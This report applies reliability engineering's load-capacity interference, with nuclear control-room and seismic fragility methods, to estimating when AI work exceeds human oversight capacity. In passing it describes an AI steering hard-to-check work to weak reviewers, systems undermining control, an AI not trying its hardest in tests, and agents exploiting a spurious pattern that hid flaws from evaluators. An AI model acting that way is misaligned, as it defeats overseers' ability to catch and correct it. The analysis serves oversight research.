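# Loss of human oversight as AI load exceeding uncertain oversight capacity

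## Load, capacity and the probability that one exceeds the other

Human oversight of artificial intelligence depends on people who watch what an AI system does, judge it, and step in when it goes wrong. How well they do this varies. One reviewer spots a fault in AI-written code that a colleague approves, and the same reviewer spots less at the end of a long shift. The amount of oversight needed also varies from task to task, and AI systems' work becomes harder to check as they grow more capable, faster and more numerous. Sometimes that work may demand more than the overseers can give, and the question is how likely this is on a given occasion or in a given year.

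Reliability engineers treat the load on a part and its capacity to bear load as two random quantities, and calculate the probability that load exceeds capacity. This established method is called load-capacity interference, or stress-strength interference in many textbooks. To use it for AI, an assessor has to define oversight, identify what loads it, and specify what would count as its failure.

### Oversight, control and the loss of either

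Oversight here means people's ability, with their tools, to observe, understand, evaluate and correct what an AI system does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give a similar working definition: a deliberate human activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so appointing a reviewer who catches nothing does not make oversight more effective. In one of their examples, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans in a hospital and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. The radiologist must be able to recognise a wrong diagnosis and have the authority and time to change it.

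Many writers use "control" as a synonym for oversight, but *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes the two. It uses "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures, such as the fixed limits engineers build into a fuel injection system that runs too fast for anyone to supervise. Oversight either consists of policy and governance or happens after the event, and it often works by detection and repair. Oversight can prevent harm only through some form of control. For example, an alarm prevents harm only if somebody can halt the machine. The definition above counts correction as part of oversight, so it includes some of what Manheim and Homewood call control. The distinction matters here because a built-in limit can reduce the overseers' load. For example, if a system can read a database but cannot write to it, its reviewers have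 fewer kinds of damage to look for.

Loss of oversight is a lasting state in which oversight no longer works, rather than a single missed error. The nearest term in the policy literature is loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies to AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Its definition covers both cases where people passively hand over control and cases where a system actively undermines it. There is no agreed definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that some refer to control and others to oversight, and that they differ on whether the loss has to be irreversible.

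Oversight can be lost gradually. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, describes "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow. Reviewers start to trust the output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests for approval tire them until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skill to review properly. All this can happen well before any failure gets past them. The interference calculation gives the probability that load exceeds capacity once. An assessor still has to decide how many such events, and of what kind, amount to a lasting loss of oversight.

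### A dam and a patent office

Engineers define load broadly. In the textbook chapter *Load–Strength Interference* from *Practical Reliability Engineering*, the load may be the torque on a shaft, the voltage on a transistor gate or the pressure on the seal of a valve. Capacity, also called strength or resistance, is the largest load the part can take, in the same units. The margin is capacity minus load, and the part fails when the margin is below zero.

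*Interference Theory for Stress and Strength*, a set of teaching notes from Auburn University, gives the example of a dam that can hold a flood of up to 20 feet. A 15-foot flood leaves a margin of 5 feet, while a 22-foot flood leaves a margin of −2 feet and the dam collapses. Flood levels average 4 feet and follow an exponential distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. The chance that a given flood exceeds 20 feet is then e^(−20/4), or 0.67%, so about one flood in 150 destroys the dam even though the average flood reaches only a fifth of its capacity.

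Applying the load-capacity model to oversight requires a load that falls on people. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes one for institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit material and an accountable person has to review it. The load is the number of submissions in a period times the reviewer time each needs. The capacity is the reviewer time available at the required depth, and review can be substantive only while load stays at or below capacity. As an invented example, suppose an office receives 200 filings that need three hours each and has 500 reviewer hours. The load is 600 hours, so the margin (capacity minus load) is minus 100 hours. Reviewers then leave some filings unread or read all of them less carefully, and either way more errors get through.

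Naito's constraint compares fixed numbers. If load grows by 30% a year while capacity stays constant, doubling the number of reviewers adds 2.6 years before load exceeds capacity, and on any given date load is either above capacity or below it. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the accompanying simulation varies its parameters only over assumed ranges. Real loads can change sharply from month to month. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times November's total, a surge that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. An office with comfortable capacity for an average month could fail badly in a month like that, and comparing averages would not reveal the risk.

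*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) discusses companies that use AI to do AI research, and defines an "oversight gap" as the oversight the work demands minus the oversight people achieve. It distinguishes capacity from achieved oversight, since a company may have the reviewers and tools but skip the review because of cost or negligence. For the interference calculation, capacity has to mean what the overseers can handle on the occasion in question, under their actual working conditions, so a figure from a well-staffed trial would overstate it.

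### Deriving the failure probability

L is the load on one occasion and C is the capacity on that occasion. In a simple first case, L is 10 with probability 3/4 and 30 with probability 1/4, while C is equally likely to be 20 or 40. Oversight fails only when L is 30 and C is 20. If load and capacity are independent, the probability of failure is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

With continuous quantities the reasoning is the same, with more terms in the sum. Take a thin slice of possible loads between x and x + dx. The load falls in that slice with probability f_L(x) dx, where f_L is the probability density of the load. Given such a load, oversight fails if capacity lies below x, which has probability F_C(x), where F_C is the cumulative distribution of capacity. If load and capacity are independent, the chance of both is the product, and adding up the slices gives the failure probability:

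$$P_f = P(L > C) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f_L(x)\,F_C(x)\,dx$$

One can also calculate this probability by finding how often the load exceeds each possible value of capacity, then averaging over the distribution of capacity. Both methods give the same answer, so the choice depends on which integral is easier.

The multiplication is valid only if load and capacity are independent. They would not be independent if reviewers were tired on days of heavy load, or if an AI system steered its hardest-to-check work towards its weakest reviewers.

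For normal distributions there is no need to do the integral. The difference of two independent normal variables is itself normal, so the margin C − L has a bell curve of its own. Its mean is the mean capacity minus the mean load. Its variance is the sum of the two variances: the means subtract, but the spreads add, since an unusually weak reviewer and an unusually hard task both push the margin down, and independent deviations do not reliably cancel. Failure is the part of that bell curve below zero:

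$$P_f = \Phi\left(-\frac{\mu_C - \mu_L}{\sqrt{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_L^2}}\right) = \Phi(-\beta)$$

Here μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The fraction β is the reliability index, the number of standard deviations between the mean margin and zero. Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026), a handout for engineering students, lists a failure probability of one in ten for an index of 1.28, one in a thousand for 3.09, and one in a million for 4.75.

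Suppose capacity has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, in the same units. The mean margin is 30. The variances, 100 and 16, add to 116, so the margin's standard deviation is √116, or 10.77. The reliability index is therefore 30/10.77, or 2.79, and the failure probability is 0.27%, about one occasion in 370.

### Why the averages are not enough

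In that example, mean capacity is 2.5 times mean load. Engineers call this ratio a safety factor, but it does not by itself determine the probability that load exceeds capacity. The table keeps mean capacity at 50 and mean load at 20 and changes only the standard deviations. All the numbers are illustrative.

| SD of capacity | SD of load | Reliability index | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
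| 10 | 4 | 2.79 | 0.27% |
| 20 | 8 | 1.39 | 8.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 5.57 | about 1 in 80 million |
| 10 | 2 | 2.94 | 0.16% |
| 5 | 4 | 4.69 | about 1.4 in a million |

Doubling both spreads makes failure about thirty times as likely, even though the safety factor stays the same. The last two rows show that halving the spread of the load alone barely lowers the failure probability, while halving the spread of capacity alone cuts it by a factor of about 1,900, because capacity supplies 100 of the 116 units of variance in the starting case. If human reviewers were like this, making them more consistent would reduce the chance of failure far more than evening out their workload.

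Most of the variation may instead be in the load. In another of Auburn University's examples, the load is exponentially distributed with a mean of 50, and capacity is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The probability of failure is 13.8%. Fixing capacity at exactly 100 only lowers this to 13.5%, while fixing the load at 50 and letting capacity vary lowers it to about three in ten million.

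The failure probability is the area to the left of zero under the curve of the margin, as a reader commenting on an article at the engineering site Accendo Reliability pointed out. Diagrams of the method usually show two bell curves instead, load on the left and capacity on the right, with their tails crossing in the middle. Many readers mistake the area under both curves for the failure probability. Another reader, commenting on a different article at the site, noted that two identical curves overlap completely, an area of 1, yet load exceeds capacity only half the time. In the 50 and 20 example, the overlap is about 2.9%, more than ten times the true 0.27%.

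The bell shape is also an assumption, and the failure probability depends heavily on it. Engineers often prefer the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm is normal, for the many quantities that cannot go below zero and vary by multiplication more than by addition. If both curves in the standard example are made lognormal with the same means and standard deviations, the failure probability falls from 0.27% to about 0.05%. An assessor who refuses to assume any shape can use Cantelli's inequality, which requires only the mean and standard deviation of the margin, but it guarantees only that the failure probability is no higher than 11.4%. The same two means and two standard deviations are therefore compatible with either a negligible risk or a serious one. Failures happen in the tails, where there is least data, and assessors should not assume that the tails are normal for AI oversight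 without checking.

### Random variation and knowledge uncertainty

The word "random" has so far covered two different things. Random variation is the difference from one occasion to the next that would remain however much data anyone collected. Knowledge uncertainty is ignorance of something fixed, which more data could reduce. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) uses the technical names, aleatory for the first, as with variation in the lifetimes of components, and epistemic for the second, as with the unknown failure rate of a new technology. In oversight, the change in a reviewer's alertness between Monday and Friday is random variation. The median difficulty of the faults that a review team can catch is fixed, so not having measured it is knowledge uncertainty. The classification depends partly on who makes it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen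 (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it. Differences between reviewers might therefore count as random for someone who knows only that one of them will get the case, and as ignorance for someone who could test each of them first. Ordinary probability distributions can represent both kinds. In the worked example of *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025), which compares protection systems, the load is the only random variation and the capacities are all knowledge uncertainty. But as Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) complain in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, engineers still often mix the two in one calculation, and where knowledge is poor the failure probability is no longer a single precise number. The 0.27% above depends on knowing the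 means and spreads, which are mostly unknown for AI oversight.

### The capability-control gap

Writers on AI risk have already come close to the load-capacity model. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a "capability-control gap":

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

The first term, load, represents the consequential capabilities of AI in a specified deployment at time t. The second, capacity, represents the combined ability of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what the AI does, which is broader than oversight as defined above. The gap is load minus capacity, the reverse of an engineer's safety margin, so a positive gap means that load exceeds capacity.

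Sienicki and Sienicki call the formula "conceptual notation" and attach no numbers or probabilities to it. They point out that to subtract one term from the other, an assessor would have to express capability as the demands it places on particular safeguards, then measure control against those same demands. Rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. They also warn that if capability grows faster than control, the widening gap may still leave an adequate margin, while a constant gap may have been unsafe all along.

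If AI load and oversight capacity were both treated as random, the gap at each date (load minus capacity) would be a distribution instead of a single value. The failure probability is the share of that distribution above zero, so an assessor could report a risk even when capacity exceeds load on average. In the standard example, the mean gap is minus 30, but failure still occurs on one occasion in 370.

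An observer who tracked only the difference between mean capacity and mean load could also see progress while failure became more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that over two years mean load rises from 20 to 30 and mean capacity from 50 to 62, so the difference grows from 30 to 32. Suppose also that the AI takes on a wider range of tasks, which raises the standard deviation of load from 4 to 8, and that the overseers are good at some of the new tasks and poor at others, which raises the standard deviation of capacity from 10 to 16. The reliability index then drops to 1.79, and the failure probability rises from 0.27% to about 3.7%.

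Treating load and capacity as probability distributions adds to the measurement problem, because the assessor now needs their spreads and the shapes of their tails as well as their averages. It also leaves unanswered another of Sienicki and Sienicki's worries, that improvements elsewhere can hide a badly guarded channel in a single overall score. The natural response is to define a separate load and capacity for each kind of failure, which multiplies the quantities to be estimated.

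Sienicki and Sienicki allow for a critical value of G beyond which control is inadequate, but they don't give it a number. If load and capacity are both random, that value follows from the failure probability people are willing to accept. A regulator who tolerated one failure in a thousand occasions would require a reliability index of 3.09. With the spreads of the standard example, mean capacity would have to exceed mean load by about 33, but the actual difference is only 30. With both spreads doubled, the required difference would be about 67. Two deployments with the same average gap can therefore differ in whether they meet the regulator's requirement.

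## Choosing the failure event and a common scale

A regulator who tolerates one failure in a thousand occasions has to define both "failure" and "occasion". The phrase "AI capability exceeds human oversight" defines neither, because it doesn't specify which people oversee which system, over what period, or what they would have failed to do. Two assessors could watch the same deployment for a year and disagree about whether this had happened. An event has a usable probability only if someone could later establish whether it occurred. Load and capacity also need the same units, or they can't be compared.

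### Four events that could count as failure

The narrowest candidate is a missed error, where a reviewer examines and approves AI work that contains a serious error. The load is how hard the error is to spot, and the capacity is the difficulty of the hardest error the reviewer would have spotted on that occasion. An organisation can estimate the failure probability by planting known errors in ordinary work and counting how many get through. But a missed error doesn't by itself mean that oversight is lost, because every reviewer misses something eventually, and a team that misses one error may catch the next.

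Overload occurs when AI systems produce work faster than people can review it, as in Naito's example of a patent office with 600 hours of filings and 500 reviewer hours. The occasion is a period of time. An office that receives most of a month's filings in one week may be overloaded for that week but not for the month. The right period depends on how long the work can wait. A patent application can wait for weeks, while an AI agent that asks permission to change a live database needs an answer soon. Overload does not imply that any of the unreviewed work was wrong.

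In a late response, people notice a problem and know what to do, but they finish acting after the harm has become unavoidable. The occasion is one incident, the load is the time people need to detect the problem, understand it, decide and act, and the capacity is the time available before the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slower version, which they call control lag, in which a company changes a deployed system faster than it can assess the changes and update its safeguards. They add that lag is not yet failure, since existing restrictions may cover a change and the company can postpone deployment until it is ready.

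Loss of oversight, the broadest candidate, means that people can no longer correct the system at all. It is a lasting state, so an assessor has no series of similar occasions to count. In the extreme version that Sienicki and Sienicki consider, humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, along with any realistic way to regain it. Nobody could confirm this by watching for a few years, because people might still recover later. An assessor who wants a checkable event needs a substitute, such as people failing to shut down a named system within 30 days of deciding to do so.

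| Event | Occasion | Load | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed error | One review of work that contains a serious error | Difficulty of spotting the error | Hardest error the reviewer would spot |
| Overload | One day, week or month | Reviewer hours needed | Reviewer hours available |
| Late response | One incident | Time required to respond | Time available before harm |
| Loss of oversight | A stated period, such as a year | No agreed measure | No agreed measure |

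Even after choosing an event, an assessor can report very different figures for the same team. Suppose a team reviews 200 pieces of AI work a week, 2% of them contain a serious error, and reviewers miss one in ten of those errors. The failure probability is then 10% per serious error, 0.2% per piece of work and, if the errors are independent, 33% per week. Readers therefore can't interpret a failure probability unless they know which of these it refers to.

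### The chance that the AI misbehaves

A reviewer can miss an error only if there is one. In the same way, an overloaded team that approves a thousand pieces of correct work has failed to oversee them, but nobody comes to harm. Harm requires the AI to misbehave and the overseers to fail on the same occasion. If M is the event that the AI misbehaves, the probability of uncaught misbehaviour is

$$P(\text{uncaught misbehaviour}) = P(M) \times P(L > C \mid M)$$

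where the vertical bar means "given that". Misbehaviour here includes honest mistakes, pursuit of a goal that nobody intended, and obedience to a harmful instruction. Other safeguards may still prevent damage, so this is an upper limit on the probability of harm.

The two factors need different evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki, drawing on earlier work on model evaluation, separate a system's ability to do something dangerous from its propensity to do it, and point out that demonstrating the ability provides little evidence about when the system would use it. Keeping the factors apart also helps people who disagree, because two assessors may differ a hundredfold on how often an AI system will misbehave and still agree on how often its reviewers would notice.

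The condition after "given that" affects the answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of an AI system's tasks are easy and 10% are hard. The system makes a serious error on 1% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. Reviewers miss 5% of the errors in easy tasks and 50% of those in hard ones. The system errs on 2.9% of tasks, and the miss rate averaged over all tasks is 9.5%, so multiplying the two suggests that 0.28% of tasks contain an uncaught error. The true figure is 1.05%, almost four times as high, because more than two-thirds of the errors occur in the hard tasks, where reviewers do worst. The load distribution therefore has to describe the occasions when the AI misbehaves, which may be very different from its ordinary work.

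Loss of oversight fits this scheme less well. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a permanent disempowerment that could coexist with survival and material prosperity, and they still count it as an existential loss. On that view, losing the ability to correct AI systems is itself a harm, even if the systems never misbehave.

### Why rescaling does not produce a common scale

Many organisations publish indices of AI capability or of the quality of safeguards. Putting one of each on a scale from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable, because the difference between them can depend on how the scales were set. Suppose an assessor measures capability as the longest software task an AI can complete, divided by the longest task in the test, and oversight as the share of recommended safeguards that a company has adopted. The AI completes 8-hour tasks and the longest task in the test takes 10 hours, so capability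 is 0.8. The company has adopted 60% of the safeguards, so oversight is 0.6, and capability appears to exceed oversight by 0.2. If the test's designers then add a 20-hour task that the AI cannot complete, capability falls to 0.4 and oversight appears to exceed it by 0.2, although neither the AI nor the company has changed.

The example illustrates Sienicki and Sienicki's warning that rescaling unrelated indices does not make them comparable. They add that the choice of scales and weights affects both the size of the gap and how quickly it seems to grow. Measuring either index more precisely would not help, because nothing connects a score of 0.8 on one with a requirement for 0.8 on the other. An assessor could establish a connection by recording which combinations of scores preceded oversight failures, but would need a long record of failures to do so.

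On a true common scale, load equals capacity exactly where oversight is about to fail. Changing the units then makes no difference. If the time required exceeds the time available in minutes, it also does so in hours. More generally, for any increasing function g,

$$P(L > C) = P\big(g(L) > g(C)\big)$$

as long as the assessor applies the same g to both sides. This makes it legitimate to work with the logarithms of times, for example. In the 0-to-1 example, by contrast, adding the 20-hour task rescaled capability and left oversight alone.

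The failure probability therefore depends only on which of the two quantities is larger. The reliability index also depends on the scale, because it is calculated from means and standard deviations, which change when the assessor switches from minutes to logarithms of minutes. Anyone who reports an index has to say on which scale they assumed the quantities were normally distributed.

### Time, volume of work, difficulty and skill

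Time is a suitable scale for late responses because everyone measures it the same way, and a clock can record both how long a response took and how long was available. But a reviewer with unlimited time may still reach the wrong conclusion. Sienicki and Sienicki list four things a human reviewer needs: usable evidence, enough time to examine it, permission to intervene and a way to change what happens. The time available covers only the second. It can also be hard to define, because some actions, such as publishing a secret, do their harm at once.

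Volume of work, measured in reviewer hours or number of items, is a suitable scale when the failure event is overload. Organisations often keep these records already, and they can add up hours across a department. But hours are not interchangeable. Ten hours from a novice may not replace one from a specialist, and a specialist's tenth hour of the day may be less effective than the first. Reviewers can also hide an overload by reading less carefully, so that recorded hours stay within capacity while they miss more errors.

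Difficulty is the natural unit for missed errors. Educational testers use item response theory to place people's ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. In the simplest version, a person has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals their ability, and a better chance if their ability is higher. Testers estimate both from the record of who answered which questions correctly. An assessor could likewise estimate reviewers' ability and errors' difficulty from which planted errors each reviewer catches. This would put oversight capacity and AI load on the same scale, and account for the quality of review as well as its speed.

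The assessor must know the right answers, however, and cannot learn much about errors harder than any in the test. A single scale also requires reviewers to broadly agree on which errors are hard, but a security specialist and a statistician may each easily catch errors that the other misses. And how hard a task is to do is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check, while a programmer may take seconds to write a line of code with a flaw that reviewers overlook for years.

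Measuring relative skill avoids the need to define difficulty. If an AI and its overseers play a competitive game repeatedly, their results can be used to rate both on one scale, as with chess players. But the ratings apply only to that game. A 200-point gap predicts who is likely to win the next round under the same rules, but real overseers work with different tools, stakes and information, and the AI may not have tried its hardest in the test.

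None of these units works for every event, so an organisation worried about missed errors, overload and late responses would have to calculate a separate probability for each. For late responses, it could start with a method nuclear engineers already use.

### Time required and time available in nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how likely the operators of a nuclear plant are to fail at a task in an emergency. One of its methods is IDHEAS-ECA, which its staff set out in the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022). Analysts split the probability of human error into two parts. P_c is the probability that operators make a mistake even though they have enough time, and P_t is the probability that they run out of time. The operators succeed only if they avoid both, so the overall probability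 of error is

$$P = 1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t)$$

The method has eight steps, which the manual applies to an emergency at a pressurised-water reactor. Step one is to describe the scenario and list the human actions that could fail. In the example, the reactor has shut down but its fuel is still giving off heat, and the steam generators that normally remove this heat have lost both their main and auxiliary water supplies. The operators must instead cool the core by pumping water into the reactor at high pressure ("feed") and opening relief valves to let hot coolant out ("bleed").

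Step two is to define the failure. The analysts define success as having enough open valves and enough running pumps, and they assume that the core will suffer damage otherwise. The clock starts when the water in the steam generators drops below a set level and stops when the operators begin feed and bleed. They also list the procedures that the crew will follow. A definition of a late response to a misbehaving AI system would likewise need a signal, an end point, a test of success and a consequence.

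Steps three to five produce P_c. The analysts consider whether the crew could fail at any of five tasks, which are detecting the signal, understanding it, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision and coordinating with other teams. They look up a probability of failure for each and adjust it for working conditions, using a list of 20 factors that includes training, fatigue and task complexity. In this example they put the probability of failing to detect the signal at 0.3%, since several signals compete for attention. They give 0.1% for understanding, 0.12% for deciding under stress, and 0.3% for execution, which they tripled to account for time pressure. Coordination does not apply, because a single crew does all the work. Together these give a P_c of 0.82%.

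Step six produces P_t, which is a load-capacity calculation with the time required as the load and the time available as the capacity:

$$P_t = P(T_{\text{req}} > T_{\text{avail}}) = \int_0^{\infty} \left[1 - F_{\text{req}}(t)\right] f_{\text{avail}}(t)\,dt$$

The bracket is the probability that the crew needs longer than t. The analysts estimate that the crew has 18 to 22 minutes before it is too late. They allow 0.5 to 2 minutes to detect, understand and decide, and 7 to 9 minutes to carry out the procedure, for a rounded total of 8 to 11 minutes.

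They then turn these ranges into lognormal distributions. They treat 18 to 22 minutes as the middle 50% of the distribution of available time, and 8 to 11 minutes as the middle 80% of the distribution of required time. The logarithm of available time then has a mean of 2.99 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and the logarithm of required time has a mean of 2.24 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Since the logarithms are normal, the reliability index follows directly:

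$$\beta = \frac{2.99 - 2.24}{\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.12^2}} \approx 3.9$$

This corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 21,000. The analysts get almost exactly the same figure, 0.0048%, by simulating a million cases. In step seven they combine the two parts, and the total remains 0.82% because P_c is about 170 times as large as P_t.

Step eight is to test how far the result depends on the assumptions. Replacing the lognormals with other standard distributions gives values of P_t from 0.0013% to 0.35%, although the overall probability of error never exceeds 1.2%. The choice of percentages, which the physics of the plant does not determine, matters even more. If the analysts had treated 18 to 22 minutes as the middle 80% of available times instead of the middle 50%, the same formula would have given a P_t of about one in ten million.

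The NRC manual also shows why capacity needs a distribution. In a separate example, the median time required is 20 minutes and the median time available is 30. When both vary, P_t is 0.29%. Fixing the available time at 30 minutes and letting only the required time vary lowers P_t to 0.013%, which underestimates it by a factor of 22.

Hunter, Pan and colleagues, in *Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application*, reworked the feed-and-bleed case for a plant that has lost outside power. Four plants with nearly identical procedures gave estimates of the time required that ranged from 2 to 8 minutes. The analysts used a median of 5 minutes and a fixed 20 minutes available. P_t was 2% if the slowest crews (the 95th percentile) took three times the median, and 0.05% if they took twice the median. Both assumptions seemed defensible, though preliminary simulator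 data supported the smaller spread.

Analysts disagree more when nobody has timed the task. In *Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions*, Franklin, Grasso and Levine (2022) applied the method to workers who have 60 seconds to escape a leak of uranium hexafluoride, a toxic gas. For a small room, they estimated that escape takes 31 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10.5 seconds, which gives a P_t of 0.29%. P_t is 26.6% in a large room and 41.2% outdoors, where the worker has to lift a heavy pin to open a gate. The three analysts estimated these times themselves, and when each calculated P_t for the large room separately, they got 1%, 2.3% and 50%.

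For the small room, the analysts gave a 14% chance that a worker would stay to finish a routine job that might be unsafe to abandon, a larger risk than running out of time. Overseers could face a similar conflict if stopping a misbehaving AI system also meant stopping a service that people depended on. An assessor who counted only minutes would miss this risk.

Researchers have extended the time calculation in ways that an AI assessor would probably need. Suh, Kim and Park (2021), in *Time uncertainty analysis method for level 2 human reliability analysis*, studied severe accidents in which several teams have to act. They estimated the time required from separate distributions for diagnosis, action, checking the result and moving portable equipment, and the time available from accident simulations. A serious AI incident might likewise involve a developer, a cloud provider and a customer,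 each with its own delays. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, separated random variation in the time required, such as differences between crews, from uncertainty due to limited knowledge of how working conditions affect it.

AI oversight lacks some of what makes the control-room calculation work. For a control room, engineers can compute the time available from the behaviour of water and heat, and crews rehearse the procedures in simulators. The NRC also offers a default spread for the time required. It comes from recorded completion times and implies that one crew in 20 takes more than about 1.6 times the median.

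Suppose, with invented numbers, that people need a median of 12 minutes to stop a misbehaving AI agent and have a median of 30 minutes to do it. With the spreads from the feed-and-bleed example, they would be too late in about one in a million incidents. But if the times varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.6 for the logarithm of the required time and 0.8 for the logarithm of the available time, people would be too late in 18% of incidents.

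### When capability is the strength

Reliability engineers have applied the load-capacity model to AI agents. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, gave agents two hours to write a program that predicts faults or wear in machines such as bearings, engines and batteries, then ran the program on machines the agent had never seen. The benchmark has 58 such cases, from 24 public datasets. In one experiment, they summarised one agent's design in a few hundred words and told another agent to carry it out.

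They interpret the results with stress-strength interference. The strength is the implementing agent's capability, θ, and the stress is the demand of the design, c. The expected score is

$$\bar{S} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta - c}{\sigma}\right) Q$$

where σ is the combined spread of capability and demand, and Q is what the finished design is worth. The first factor is the probability that the agent completes the design. If the formula is right, outcomes should be predictable when capability is far above or below demand, and erratic when the two are close.

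Repeat runs fit this pattern. Each agent carried out the other's designs twice, and a run passed if it matched the score of the design's author. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the strongest agent in the study, and the designs by the weaker GPT-6 Luna were well within its capability. Its two runs had the same result in 56 of the 58 cases. When Luna carried out Astra's more demanding designs, its two runs agreed in only 47.

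Two runs agreed in 47 of the 58 cases. Chen and colleagues describe outcomes near the threshold as close to a coin toss, but if all 58 cases had been coin tosses, the runs would have agreed in only about 29. Agreement in 47 is what one would expect if 36 cases were settled and 22 were coin tosses. The comparison also changes both the implementer and the designs, so Astra may just be the steadier agent. The researchers proposed the formula after seeing the results and did not test it by estimating θ, c and σ and then predicting new outcomes.

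Their results for a smaller model show how hard it is to measure load. Qwen3.6, which can run on a single workstation, delivered a working program in 57% of runs without a design to follow and in 32% with Astra's designs. The researchers scored each design's load by features such as the lines of code, the number of models and the outside software it needed. When they ranked Astra's and Luna's designs together by load, more than half of Astra's fell in the heaviest third, and Qwen3.6 delivered a working program from those only about one time in five. But when Astra simplified its designs by removing much of what the score counted, Qwen3.6 still delivered in only 31% of runs. The load score was correlated with failure but did not capture what made the designs demanding. An index of how hard AI work is to oversee could have the same defect, and people would discover it only when they lowered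 the index and reviewers did no better.

Capability is the strength in this study but adds to the load in AI oversight, because the failure events differ. Chen and colleagues count a failure when an agent cannot complete a design, which more capability makes less likely. Oversight fails when people cannot catch what the agent has done wrong, and more capability can make that more likely, even if the agent also makes fewer mistakes.

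One of their datasets shows capability acting as a load on its evaluators. The data came from air-handling units in which experimenters had introduced faults on the same schedule, so the time of a reading was enough to predict a fault. Most of the large, leading models found and used this pattern, which the rules allowed, but their programs would have been useless in a real building. Testing on units the agents had never seen could not reveal the problem, however often a reviewer repeated the test, because those units shared the schedule. The researchers exposed it by shifting each unit's clock by a random amount. Scores of up to 86 out of 100 fell to about 18 or less, and the leading models lost nearly all of their advantage over the small ones.

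## Fragility curves: how nuclear engineers handle uncertain capacity

Engineers design each nuclear plant to survive a chosen earthquake, called the "safe-shutdown earthquake", but stronger ones are possible. To estimate how likely a stronger earthquake is to damage the reactor core, analysts need the capacity of the plant's walls, tanks and switchgear under loads this equipment has never experienced. A plant may run for decades without experiencing even the earthquake it was designed for, so analysts infer capacity from design calculations, tests, records of past earthquakes and judgment, and their estimates may be badly wrong. An assessor of AI oversight has a similar problem when the AI system is more capable than any its overseers have dealt with.

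Nuclear engineers gave capacity two separate spreads, one for random variation and one for uncertainty in their knowledge. *Improvement of the Component Fragility Evaluation* (Yamada, Ebisawa and colleagues, 2016) dates the first complete earthquake risk assessment of a commercial plant to 1981, at Zion in Illinois. *Validation of Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessments of Nuclear Power Plants* (Ellingwood, 1994), a review for the NRC, reports that engineers had assessed more than two dozen American plants by the early 1990s.

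### A median and two spreads

A component's fragility is the probability that it fails under a given load. For earthquakes, engineers usually measure load as peak ground acceleration, in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. A fragility curve plots the probability of failure against the load, rising from 0 at loads the component is certain to survive to 1 at loads where it is certain to fail. The curve is the cumulative distribution of the component's capacity, which is F_C in the interference integral.

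The standard model writes capacity as a product:

$$C = C_m\,\varepsilon_R\,\varepsilon_U$$

C_m is the engineers' best estimate of the median capacity. The factor ε_R represents random variation and takes a new value in every earthquake. The factor ε_U represents knowledge uncertainty. It is the ratio of the true median to the estimated one, a fixed number that nobody knows. Both factors are lognormal with a median of 1, and the standard deviations of their logarithms are β_R and β_U. (Engineers also use β for the reliability index, but a β with a subscript is always a spread.) A spread of 0.3 means the factor lies between 0.74 and 1.35 with a probability of about two-thirds.

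Analysts have to decide which spread each source of doubt belongs to. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide *Probabilistic safety assessment for seismic events* (1993) assigns the detailed pattern of shaking to random variation, because no amount of study will predict it. It assigns soil stiffness and material strength mainly to knowledge uncertainty. The concrete in an existing wall, for example, has some definite strength, even if nobody has measured it. Other properties, such as how far a structure can deform before it breaks, contribute to both spreads. The guide describes the distinction as ultimately artificial, since perfect knowledge would make even earthquakes predictable.

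β_R also includes something that seems to belong to the load. Two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can differ in duration and frequency, and one may break a pipe that the other leaves intact. Since the horizontal axis records only peak acceleration, the model treats that difference as variation in the pipe's capacity.

### The family of curves

Suppose first that the true median is known to be M. The component fails at load x if Mε_R is less than x, or equivalently if ln ε_R is less than ln(x/M). As ln ε_R is normal with standard deviation β_R, the probability of failure is

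$$F(x \mid M) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(x/M)}{\beta_R}\right)$$

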